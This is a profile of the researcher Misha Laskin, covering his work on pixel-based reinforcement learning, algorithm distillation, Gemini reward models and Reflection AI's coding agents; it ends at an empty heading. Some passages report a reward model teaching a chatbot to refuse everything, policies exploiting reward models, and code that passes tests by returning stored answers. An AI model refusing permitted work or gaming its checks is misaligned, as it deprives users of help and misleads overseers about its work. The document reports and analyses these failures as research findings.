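# Misha Laskin: reinforcement learning research and public statements as chief executive of Reflection AI

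## Berkeley, to 2021: learning to act from pixels with CURL and RAD

Misha Laskin, who published research as Michael Laskin, is a reinforcement learning researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, which Laskin founded in 2024 with Ioannis Antonoglou. Laskin went from theoretical physics at Yale and Chicago to a first startup, a postdoctoral post at the University of California, Berkeley, and then Google DeepMind, according to *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai*, by the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu. At Berkeley, Laskin worked on getting programs to learn from camera images without an enormous number of tries. The main results are in two papers from 2020. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) proposed one method, and *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, or RAD (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), proposed a simpler one that performed better.

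### Why images made learning slow

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In cartpole swing-up, a simulated task, a pole hangs from a cart and the system has to push the cart back and forth until the pole swings up and stays balanced. At every time step the system receives an observation, picks an action (which way to push, and how hard) and gets a reward, a number that is higher when the pole is close to upright. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network. A rollout is one attempt from start to finish. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. In the Berkeley experiments on simulated bodies, each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99.

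Most of those experiments use the algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. One network, the critic, estimates Q(o, a), the reward that will follow if the system takes action a after seeing observation o. The critic's training target is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. SAC then adjusts the policy to favor actions with a high Q, with a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

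This works well when the observation is the true state of the simulation, a handful of numbers giving the positions and velocities of the joints. With images, one observation is three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. It includes several frames because a single one does not show which way anything is moving. The images contain the angle of the pole, but an encoder, a network that compresses them into a short vector, has to learn how to extract it. In plain SAC, the encoder's only training signal is the critic's error in predicting reward.

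In tests by Laskin and colleagues, SAC scored much lower when it learned from pixels than when it had the simulator's true state. After 100,000 steps on cartpole swing-up, it scored 200 from pixels and 835 from state, out of a possible 1,000. On a task where a two-legged body has to walk, it still scored only 42 from pixels after 500,000 steps, compared with 948 from state.

Extra steps take more computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot they take months. Srinivas and colleagues cite a grasping project that needed a farm of robot arms to collect its data. A method's sample efficiency is the number of steps it needs to reach a given score. The hope behind both papers was that learning from pixels need not take so many more steps than learning from state, since a good enough encoder should make the two nearly equivalent if the state is visible in the images.

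### CURL: matching two crops of the same scene

CURL stands for Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning, and Aravind Srinivas and Laskin were its equal first authors. The method gives the encoder a second training task that needs no reward. The task came from computer vision, where networks had recently learned good image features by matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Vision researchers had millions of photographs to start from, but an RL system has only the images it has collected so far, and it has to learn to interpret them while it learns to act.

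On the simulated control tasks, one training update goes like this:

1. Draw 512 observations from the replay buffer. Each is a stack of three consecutive frames of 100×100 pixels.
2. Cut two 84×84 windows out of each stack, at random positions. Within one copy the window sits at the same place in all three frames, so the motion between frames survives. One copy is the query and the other is the key.
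3. Pass the query through the query encoder, which outputs a vector q of 50 numbers, and the key through the key encoder, which outputs a vector k. The key encoder never trains directly. After each update its weights become 95% of their old value plus 5% of the query encoder's weights, so it trails behind as a slow average.
4. Score each query against every key in the batch with the bilinear product qᵀWk, where W is a 50×50 matrix of learned weights. The key from the same observation is the positive, k₊. The other 511 are negatives.
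5. Change the query encoder and W so that the positive scores higher relative to the negatives.

The loss that drives the last step is InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / ( exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ) ]

The sum runs over the negatives. The fraction is the probability of picking the right key if higher scores get exponentially more weight, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as it stands would push matching pairs apart. The paper's pseudocode uses ordinary cross-entropy, which has the sign right.)

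Suppose the positive scores 2 and there are two negatives, each at 0. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.79, and the loss is −log 0.79 = 0.24. With the full 511 negatives at 0, the probability falls to 0.014 and the loss rises to 4.25. A large batch therefore makes the task much harder, and the encoder has to learn what distinguishes one moment of the simulation from hundreds of similar ones.

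The cropped queries also go to SAC as the input to the policy and the critic, so the RL half of the system trains on randomly cropped images too, which turned out to matter a great deal. The encoder learns from the contrastive and RL losses with equal weight.

Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on 26 Atari games and on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve moving simulated bodies. Their best-known result is that after 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading method that learns a predictive model of its environment (560 against 296). That median covers the 6 control tasks for which rival methods had scores available. On the same six tasks, SAC with the true state had a median of about 779, still well above CURL. By 500,000 steps the gap had almost closed, with CURL at 914 and SAC at 923. The paper's claim that CURL nearly matches state-based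 learning is therefore fair at 500,000 steps but generous at 100,000.

The Atari results were more mixed. Each method got 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, and scores were normalised so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. CURL's median over the 26 games was 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for Efficient Rainbow, the algorithm to which CURL added its contrastive loss, and 14.4% for SimPLe, which also learns a model of the game. But SimPLe had a higher mean than CURL, 44.3% to 38.1%. Individual games can strongly affect the mean. In Crazy Climber, for example, SimPLe scored about 200% and CURL about 5%. CURL improved on Efficient Rainbow in 19 of the 26 games, but the paper's claim of a 1.2-fold gain over prior methods holds only for the median.

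### RAD: the same idea without the contrastive loss

Laskin and Kimin Lee were equal first authors of the follow-up, which took most of CURL's machinery away. RAD has no key encoder, no matrix W and no contrastive loss. It is an ordinary RL algorithm that trains on randomly altered images. These are the mean scores that Laskin and colleagues report at 100,000 steps:

| Task | SAC from pixels | CURL | RAD | SAC from true state |
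|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing-up | 200 | 582 | 828 | 835 |
| Finger, spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 811 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 746 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 616 |
| Walker, walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 891 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 746 |

(For plain SAC from pixels this is a better guide than the CURL paper, where the scores at 100,000 steps just repeat those at 500,000.)

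RAD beat CURL on every task, and on four of the six it matched or beat SAC given the true state. The CURL paper had credited the contrastive loss for its improvement over SAC, but CURL had also added random crops. If altered images alone raise the cartpole score from 200 to 828, then the contrastive loss was not necessary for CURL's rise to 582, and it may even have hurt performance.

However, RAD both removed a loss and altered the images differently, so the increase from 582 to 828 on cartpole can't be credited to either change alone. On every task in the table except the walker, RAD replaced CURL's crop with random translation, which places the whole 100×100 image at a random position inside an empty 108×108 frame.

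Laskin and colleagues described ten ways to alter the images, including flips, rotations, colour changes and black patches, and compared six of them, alone and in pairs, on the walker. Random cropping alone worked best by a wide margin. A crop hides a border of the image and shifts what remains. When they tested these two effects separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the shift. On some tasks, shifting the image within a frame just two pixels larger was enough.

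A group at New York University independently found the same trick and better explained why it works. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) trained plain SAC with five encoders ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Larger encoders did worse, which is a sign of overfitting, where a big network with little data learns accidental features of the particular images in its memory. With the images randomly shifted by up to four pixels, all five encoders performed about equally well, and much better than before.

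Their method, DrQ, adds a second step. Shifting an image by a few pixels does not change the situation it shows, so its true Q should not change either. DrQ therefore averages the critic's training target over K shifted copies of the next observation, and the critic's error over M shifted copies of the current one, which makes both less noisy. In the control experiments K and M were both 2. With K = M = 1, DrQ is the same method as RAD, apart from settings and the type of image alteration. The DrQ paper reports a score of 759 on cartpole at 100,000 steps, and scores above CURL's published ones on all six tasks. Two groups found the effect separately, with different code, which is decent evidence that it was real.

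Laskin and colleagues also tested whether image augmentation helps a policy play game levels it has never seen. In BigFish, a game where a fish grows by eating smaller ones, training on 200 levels gave a test score of 4.3 without augmentation and 6.7 with random crops. Training with random crops on only 100 levels gave 5.4, still higher than 200 levels without augmentation. Random crops gave no gain in Jumper, where the map's layout changes as well as its appearance. These results are averages over three runs, which is a small sample.

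Srinivas and colleagues note that many researchers were publicly asking whether RAD made CURL pointless, and they respond in an appendix. They concede that RAD and DrQ will probably do better where rewards are plentiful, because those methods optimise only the reward. Where there is no reward, CURL can still learn, unlike RAD. In one experiment, SAC received unaltered images and only the contrastive loss used crops. This still doubled plain SAC's score on average at 500,000 steps, so the loss helps by itself. In another, the image-processing layers learned from the contrastive loss alone, and the system still reached near-optimal scores on many tasks, with the running cheetah as the main exception.

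The second experiment is closer to their argument but supports it only partly. A policy learning from reward had collected all the images, so the reward still determined what the encoder saw. The case for using CURL where there are no rewards was plausible in 2020, but the paper did not test it directly.

### What later tests found

Two years later, Li, Shang and colleagues made the missing comparison between CURL and the same crop without the contrastive loss, in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022). They ran each method ten times on the six tasks above and averaged the middle half of the runs. On cartpole at 100,000 steps, unmodified SAC scored 225, SAC with only CURL's crop scored 563, and full CURL scored 472. RAD scored 786 and DrQ scored 692.

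The cartpole runs varied a lot (the standard deviation for the crop alone was 235), so the gap between 563 and 472 does not show that the contrastive loss did harm. The six tasks together are more informative. CURL was ahead of the bare crop on three and behind on three. On a combined scale, where a method that was average on every task would score 0, CURL scored 1.1, the crop 1.0, RAD 5.3 and DrQ 6.0. The contrastive loss therefore added almost nothing once the crop was in place, while the choice of alteration made a big difference. This mostly confirms the reading that RAD had suggested and removes the doubt about the mixed comparison.

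Like CURL's loss, many other self-supervised losses failed to improve on cropping alone. Li and colleagues compared 19 methods that used an extra self-supervised loss with cropping alone, and 11 did no better. They then ran an evolutionary search for the best mixture of losses, which scored slightly higher than RAD but lower than DrQ. On a real robot arm reaching for a cube, SAC learned nothing useful without altered images, and cropping alone beat both CURL and the evolved mixture.

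On Atari, by contrast, feeding augmented images to Efficient Rainbow made it slightly worse overall. Augmentation helps a lot on control tasks seen from a fixed camera, but the title of the DrQ paper overstates its benefits.

CURL's Atari result has held up worst. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained CURL, Efficient Rainbow and several other methods 100 times on each of the 26 games. They found that reliably estimating a median score on this benchmark takes roughly 50 to 100 runs. Srinivas and Laskin had used 20 runs for CURL, far more than the usual three to five, so they had been more careful than most about the number of runs.

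The bigger problem was how they had scored each run. CURL's figure was the best of ten evaluations during training, whereas the usual practice was to report the score at the end. The best of ten noisy measurements is always flattering: if they were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would sit about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Efficient Rainbow in the same way, it came out far above CURL's published numbers. On equal terms, the baseline was probably the better method, and the improvement that the CURL paper had reported over it was a product of the scoring. (Agarwal and colleagues thank both Laskin and Srinivas for discussions.)

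They also found that the margins of error of CURL, RAD, DrQ and their rivals overlapped heavily on the DeepMind Control Suite, so many of the reported improvements were probably chance. That is good reason to doubt the order of RAD and DrQ. It matters much less for the main finding, because separate groups reproduced the jump from around 200 to around 800 on cartpole, which is well outside the noise.

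More recent work uses harder images, and simple augmentation still does well on them. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025) trained systems to solve a 3×3 sliding puzzle whose tiles are pieces of a photograph, with ten photographs in rotation. With little tuning, SAC needed 2.0 million steps to reach an 80% success rate, SAC with RAD needed 0.8 million, and SAC with CURL needed 5.2 million. DreamerV3, a successor to the method that CURL had beaten, coped best as the number of photographs grew. But PPO, SAC and DreamerV3 all solved almost none of the puzzles when the photographs were not in the training set.

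## DeepMind, to early 2024: in-context reinforcement learning and Gemini's reward models

Laskin's next line of work changed the RL algorithm itself, whereas CURL and RAD had changed only how it learned from images. The new work used transformers, the neural networks behind language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

### Decision Transformer

The first step was *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which Laskin co-wrote at Berkeley as the sixth of nine authors. It replaced the critic and its estimates of future reward with plain prediction. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Laskin's company, describes it as the most cited paper he co-wrote there.

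The method starts from recorded rollouts and labels every step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. If a rollout earned rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, the labels are 3, 3, 2 and 2. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go. To use it, you set a high target return, let the model act, and subtract each reward from the target as it arrives.

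Trained on 1% of a standard dataset for four Atari games, Decision Transformer beat the strongest rival, CQL, on Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) and narrowly on Seaquest, came close on Pong, and lost badly on Qbert (15.4 to 104.2). Chen and colleagues also asked whether it was just copying the best examples. On two of three tasks with mediocre data, imitating only the top 10% of the data scored slightly higher than Decision Transformer, so on those tasks it may have been doing little more than that. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the method's central limitation as difficulty with "trajectory stitching", which means joining the good start of one rollout to the good ending of another.

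### Algorithm distillation: copying the process of learning

A trained Decision Transformer does not improve with practice unless someone retrains it. Laskin tried to remove this limit at DeepMind, where he joined a team under Volodymyr Mnih that worked on general agents. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier transformers could not improve by trial and error because they were not trained on sequences that showed learning. Either the data came from experts that had already finished learning, or the sequences were too short to show any progress.

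Their method works like this:

1. Take many tasks of the same kind, such as finding a hidden goal whose position varies, and run an ordinary RL algorithm on each one from scratch.
2. Save every observation, action and reward in order, from the first clumsy rollouts to the last competent ones. This is the learning history.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from the part of the history just before it, in a window long enough to cover several rollouts.
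4. Freeze the transformer's weights and give it a new task with an empty window, which it fills with its own actions and the rewards they earn.

The loss is the ordinary one for prediction:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the source algorithm's action at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the history before that step, oₜ is the current observation, and the sum runs over all steps and tasks. The formula doesn't directly train the transformer to earn reward. But the policy in the data keeps improving, so an accurate prediction has to match a policy slightly better than the one in the window. On a new task, that slightly better action is added to the window, and the next prediction improves on it again.

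The team chose tasks where the observation does not give away the goal, so that a system can only find it by trying.

| Environment | Task | Rollout length | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Bandit | Find which of 10 arms pay out | 100 trials | UCB |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9×9 grid | 20 steps | A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17×17 grid, with a single reward | 20 steps | A3C |
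| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps | A3C |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, from pixels | 50 steps | DQN |

(UCB is a simple rule for choosing between uncertain options. A3C and DQN are standard deep RL algorithms.)

The most informative baseline was expert distillation, which used the same transformer and long window but trained only on data from finished experts. It failed to learn in most settings because experts never have to search, so its training data contained no examples of searching. Algorithm distillation improved with practice in every environment. On the grid tasks it matched the final score of RL², a method that learns how to learn by interacting with the environment directly, and on Watermaze it came within 13%. RL² had a billion steps of practice, so this is a strong result for a system that trained only on recordings.

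The bandit task tested whether the transformer had learned a general procedure. In training, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward 95% of the time, while in testing the even-numbered arms were. Algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did poorly after the switch.

The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer steps than the algorithm it imitated, but much of this comes from how the team prepared the data. A3C ran 100 copies in parallel and DQN ran 16, each algorithm training a single policy across all its copies, and the dataset kept each copy's experience separate. In any one copy's history, the policy therefore improves much faster than it could have from that copy's experience alone. In a second test with a single copy, the team kept only every tenth rollout, reducing a learning history of 2,000 rollouts to 200, and the transformer again learned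 faster than the original algorithm.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to produce the recordings. For that second test, A3C trained on each of 2,048 tasks for 2,000 rollouts of up to 50 steps, or up to about 205 million steps in total. That could be worthwhile for solving many similar tasks, but not for solving just one.

The transformer needed a wide variety of training tasks to learn new ones. Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible tasks. After training on 18 or fewer, the transformer showed no learning on new tasks. With 37 to 151 it learned a little, and the versions trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best. The context window also had to cover two to four rollouts before the transformer learned a near-optimal procedure.

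Laskin and colleagues name the context window as the main limitation. Four rollouts of 50 steps take up 200 steps, but an Atari game can last thousands. With 1,000-step games, the window would have to be 20 times longer, and since a transformer's computation grows with the square of the length, it would need about 400 times as much computation. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still calls the need for long histories a bottleneck in complex domains. But *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the central idea. In a grid world with safety constraints, models trained on artificial histories, made by adding noise to an expert, generalised poorly compared with models trained on real ones.

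### Turning to language models

Laskin abruptly lost interest in this line of work when ChatGPT came out. In March 2025 Laskin told Hsu, on the podcast Manifold, about giving a talk at NeurIPS in New Orleans that day and wondering, "why am I saying these words?" RL had produced superhuman players of single games that nobody knew how to make general, while ChatGPT was weak but could attempt almost anything. Laskin also concluded that predicting the next word of internet text had turned out to be the best way to get a system that learns from a few examples, which is close to the goal of algorithm distillation on small grids. After the conference, Laskin dropped everything else and joined a small group that became the RL team for Gemini, Google's family of language models.

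### How a reward model works

Google's Gemini Team describes the training in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). After learning to predict text, the model goes through post-training, where it first learns to imitate good example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare different answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and RL trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People compare answers because, for many abilities, judging which of two is better is easier than writing an ideal one.

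The report's section on post-training gives no formula, but the standard one is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, r. Suppose it gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.18 = 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other, about 4.5 times as strongly. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

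In the RL stage, the language model is the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are only reliable for answers similar to the ones people compared.

The Gemini Team built its reward models from copies of the language model taken after the imitation stage, and modified their architecture to handle several objectives. It collected feedback on qualities including creativity, factuality and safety. The team reports that RLHF improved on imitation alone, but its account of the method does not give the size of the improvement, so it is hard to tell how much the reward models contributed.

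### Laskin's part in Gemini

eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* (2025) credits Laskin with leading reward modelling for Gemini. Laskin had made the same claim a year earlier on a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*: "I led reward model training", while Ioannis Antonoglou led RLHF. A biography on Sessionize, a site where conference speakers supply their own details, is more modest. It describes Laskin as a former staff research scientist who worked on the Gemini RL team.

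The Gemini report lists Michael Laskin as one of several hundred core contributors, whom it defines as people with "significant impact throughout the project". The report names Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser as co-leads for RL techniques, David Silver as a co-lead for fine-tuning, Amelia Glaese as lead for human data, and Slav Petrov as overall lead for post-training. It has no separate heading for reward modelling.

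These accounts are compatible, since Laskin could easily have led reward-model training within the RL team without holding one of the report's formal lead roles. But the claim that he led it seems to come from Laskin himself and from press reports that probably repeat what he said. The reward models also depended on many other people, especially those who collected the human comparisons.

### Why Go was easier

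On the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2024, Laskin called the lack of a "ground truth reward" perhaps the key difference between language models and Go. The rules of Go determine who won, but there is no equivalent for judging whether a chatbot's answer was good, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. The policy eventually finds answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Laskin's example was a chatbot that should decline certain sensitive questions. If the developers add comparisons in which a polite refusal wins, but none in which a refusal loses to a helpful answer, the reward model may learn that refusing is always good. RL then trains the chatbot to refuse everything. The obvious fix is to collect the missing comparisons and retrain the reward model. The Gemini report describes a loop of this kind, in which RL repeatedly pushes the reward model to its limits and new data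 improves it.

Laskin pointed out that Gemini and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, followed the same broad recipe of imitation first and then RL. AlphaGo could also search through future moves, but looking ahead is useless if you misjudge every position. Like a chatbot's reward model, AlphaGo's judgement of positions was learned and could be wrong, but it was corrected by the result of every finished game, whereas a reward model is corrected only when people supply more comparisons.

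Laskin went further and said that with a ground-truth reward "you're kind of guaranteed success". That is too strong, because RL has no good behaviour to reinforce if a system never succeeds at a task, as Laskin explained in the same conversation.

The evidence for the exploitation problem is better. Laskin recommended an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), as underrated. It used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and later fell. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the result, the curve for RL is:

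R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true quality, and d is the distance training has moved the policy from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. A better reward model can move the peak, but whatever the constants, the gain peaks and then falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance.

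The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. So Laskin had good grounds for calling this the fundamental problem of post-training, although both studies used a model in place of human judgement. It is less clear how much extra human data helps, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original paper found no explicit law for it.

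### Rewards that a program can check

By the Manifold interview in March 2025, RL for mathematics and coding no longer needed a network to predict what people would prefer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn by RL on problems where a program can check the result, and correct attempts are reinforced. Laskin had not been on Google's reasoning team, but saw this as confirmation that RL had always worked and had just needed a good reward, and now described RLHF, the method behind the Gemini work, as "a pretty weak form of reinforcement learning".

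An automatic check is harder to fool than a reward model, but unlike the rules of Go, it can still be fooled. Laskin had said in 2024 that code can pass its unit tests and still be wrong. If the tests for a sorting program contain only three lists, a program that just returns three stored answers will pass. Laskin repeated the warning in 2025, saying that a model can exploit any check that you can't trust. Many tasks also had no check at all. Laskin noted that nobody had a large and varied collection of web browser tasks with rewards attached.

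## March 2024 to September 2025: coding agents as the route to superintelligence

Laskin and Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in March 2024, according to *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant* (Çıtak, 2025). They wanted to build agents, models that use tools such as a code editor or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps. Over the next year and a half, Laskin narrowed his public case for the company from agents of every kind to coding agents, while its first product only answered questions about code.

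### Breadth without depth

On the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2024, Laskin described AI systems by their breadth (the range of tasks they can attempt) and their depth (the complexity of the tasks they can finish). He said AlphaGo was probably the deepest agent anyone had built, but it couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could attempt almost anything, but they were unreliable on tasks with many steps. Laskin said the large labs had concentrated on breadth, and "someone needs to solve the depth problem too".

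Depth is hard because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake. It then finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of the 100-step tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right. (This is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes, for example by running a test, and fixes them.)

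In 2024 the best coding agents solved between 13% and the high teens of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from software projects on GitHub. Many of these agents were ordinary language models that developers guided through the task with a fixed series of prompts. Laskin expected this approach to disappear, and thought developers would instead state the goal in the prompt and leave the planning to the model. He cited the RL researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computing power, through learning and search, eventually beat methods that rely on human rules of thumb.

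Laskin also said that "to me, safety is reliability", meaning that a safe agent does what you intended and doesn't break things on your computer. This definition leaves out misuse, since an agent can work reliably for someone with bad intentions. It also makes safety depend on checking whether the agent did the task properly, which Laskin considered the fundamental problem for agents.

In the same interview, Laskin estimated that the field was "three or so years away from something that resembles a digital AGI", a system with both breadth and depth. That would mean about 2027. Laskin also said that the big companies were treating depth as a "side quest", and that solving it would therefore take a company that worked on nothing else.

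### The two-step plan

At that point Reflection was considering web agents, coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer, because success in several environments would show that its training recipe was general. By the end of the year Laskin was emphasising code. His talk *Reflection AI* at the NeurIPS conference on 14 December 2024 was about the difficulty of training autonomous coding models.

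Reflection AI launched publicly on 7 March 2025 with $130 million in funding (SiliconANGLE, *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding*, 2025). Its launch essay, *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), proposes building a superintelligent autonomous coding system, then using the same blueprint for every other kind of work on a computer. The argument relies on four premises, any of which could be true without the others.

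In a launch interview with the podcast Latent Space, Laskin said that code suits language models better than graphical interfaces do. According to Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, a machine-written summary of the interview, code is an "ergonomic" interface for a language model because the model learned from text. Clicking through a graphical program takes fine mouse movements, which developers would need to collect a lot of noisy data to teach.

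Software can control most other digital work. A chapter title in The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) calls coding the "Hands, Legs & Brain for AI". The comparison to hands and legs is easy to defend, since most business software accepts commands from other programs, and an agent that has to update 500 customer records can write a short script instead of filling in 500 forms. The comparison to a brain is more doubtful, because being able to write a script that sends a thousand emails doesn't mean knowing what the emails should say.

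**RL can improve coding because a program can check the result.** In the 2024 interview, Laskin said the training needs tasks, an environment to run them in, an algorithm, and a way to verify results at scale. The agent's starting success rate also matters, because RL can only reinforce successes. An agent that solves a task 13% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. Laskin therefore saw the prompted agents of 2024, though weak, as a good place to start.

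On Manifold in March 2025, Laskin described DeepSeek's R1 as still a fairly weak, "single step" form of RL, because the model's answer is its only action. An agent thinks, acts, sees what happened and thinks again, so training has to assign credit for the final result across many actions. Laskin expected RL to keep improving such systems as long as the verification was good and the model tried sensible strategies. The typical curve is log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. "There's basically no ceiling that we know of," Laskin told Kosner, in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*. But even without a ceiling, further progress can require far more training. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 50 to 80 takes a thousand times as much.

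Reflection AI calls it a core belief that real customers' tasks are better tests than benchmarks. According to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), Laskin dismissed the pursuit of benchmark scores as an "ego play" in July 2025 and preferred RL on real company work, even if the resulting system scored lower on benchmarks. Customers bring problems that a benchmark's designers never thought of. But outsiders can't repeat a test on a customer's private code, so they have to trust the company that reports the result.

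### Would the ability transfer, or only the recipe?

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the second step of the plan. The essay's brief argument for that step is that once a system can plan, write and refine complex software, similar capabilities will "seamlessly transfer" to other computer work.

By contrast, Laskin said on Manifold in the same month that RL "couples to the environment that you train it in", so a model trained with a particular code editor or browser masters those tools and "actually loses generality". Laskin compared this to AlphaGo, which was tied to the Go board, and guessed that OpenAI had built its Deep Research product by training a reasoning model further on that product's own search tools. Laskin allowed that very general training might carry over to some new tools, and thought the coupling could be a benefit because it gives more depth in the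 chosen environment.

The two statements are compatible if "blueprint" means the training method. Reflection would first train an agent on coding, then use the same methods with new tasks and checks for accounting, then law, then other fields. This plan is reasonable, but even after coding is solved, Reflection would still have to do the hard part, which is finding good checks for each kind of work. Under this reading, the claim is also much weaker than the one in the essay.

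In July 2025, Laskin gave theoretical physics as an example of the difficulty. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he argued that training a system for it would require a simulation of what working physicists do, that few experts could help build one, and that the cost would be hard to justify. He knew of no company doing this. Such a simulation would hardly be necessary if coding ability transferred seamlessly to physics.

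### What Laskin meant by superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability. In March 2025, Reflection AI defined it as "an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer", and added that the system would discover better ways of doing the work. The definition excludes physical work but is still very broad.

By July, Laskin had narrowed his target to superintelligence for a single company. According to the notes for The MAD Podcast, he thought superintelligence became a "tractable engineering problem" at that scale, and that "organizational" superintelligence was better than "general" superintelligence for real work. The system would be an oracle with the best engineer's depth of knowledge about every code repository, work ticket and passing remark in the company.

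The notes to Conviction's *Asimov*, an episode of the podcast No Priors, begin: "Superintelligence, at least in an academic sense, has already been achieved." They then give Laskin's view that the next step should focus more on users and their problems. The wording is the show's. The opening sentence probably refers to game-playing programs, since the launch essay had called AlphaGo and related programs "narrow superintelligent systems".

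These definitions set very different standards. An oracle that could answer any question about one company's software could meet the July definition without doing most of anyone's work or acting on its own. Laskin was right that a vague goal is hard to build towards, and a company can at least test whether an oracle answers its engineers' questions. But meeting the July definition would be weak evidence that a system meeting the March definition was close.

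### Asimov

Reflection released its first product, Asimov, on 16 July 2025. Laskin complained that existing coding agents began every session with no information about the code or the company, a problem TBPN Digest describes as "amnesia".

Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* describes Asimov as reading whole codebases, design documents, GitHub discussions and chat history. The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov* also lists emails and project status reports. Engineers can also teach it how something works by typing "@asimov remember" followed by the fact. The whole team shares these memories, and the organisation controls who may edit them.

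Suppose an engineer asks why the payment system retries a failed charge three times:

1. Several small agents, the retrievers, search the code, documents and conversations. Each has a long context window, so it can read a lot of text at once.
2. They pass the relevant extracts to one large reasoning agent, the combiner, which has a short window.
3. The combiner puts the extracts together and writes the answer, perhaps that a bank had asked for three attempts in an old email.

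This keeps the expensive model's input short and so saves computation. The weakness is that the combiner can't use anything the retrievers miss.

Asimov runs inside the customer's cloud systems, and Reflection AI told reporters that it does not train on customer data. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, was still concerned that Asimov would read private messages between colleagues. He called the idea promising but unproven, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025).

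It is unclear how much of Asimov came from Reflection's own RL. The Decoder describes open-source models that Reflection had trained further with RL, using synthetic data and data from human annotators. Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI Launches Asimov* describes a launch version that ran on third-party models while Reflection trained its own. Both accounts could be true if the third-party models were open models Reflection had modified. But if the launch version used unmodified models, its quality is evidence for the retrieval design, not for Laskin's views on RL.

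### The comparison with Claude Code

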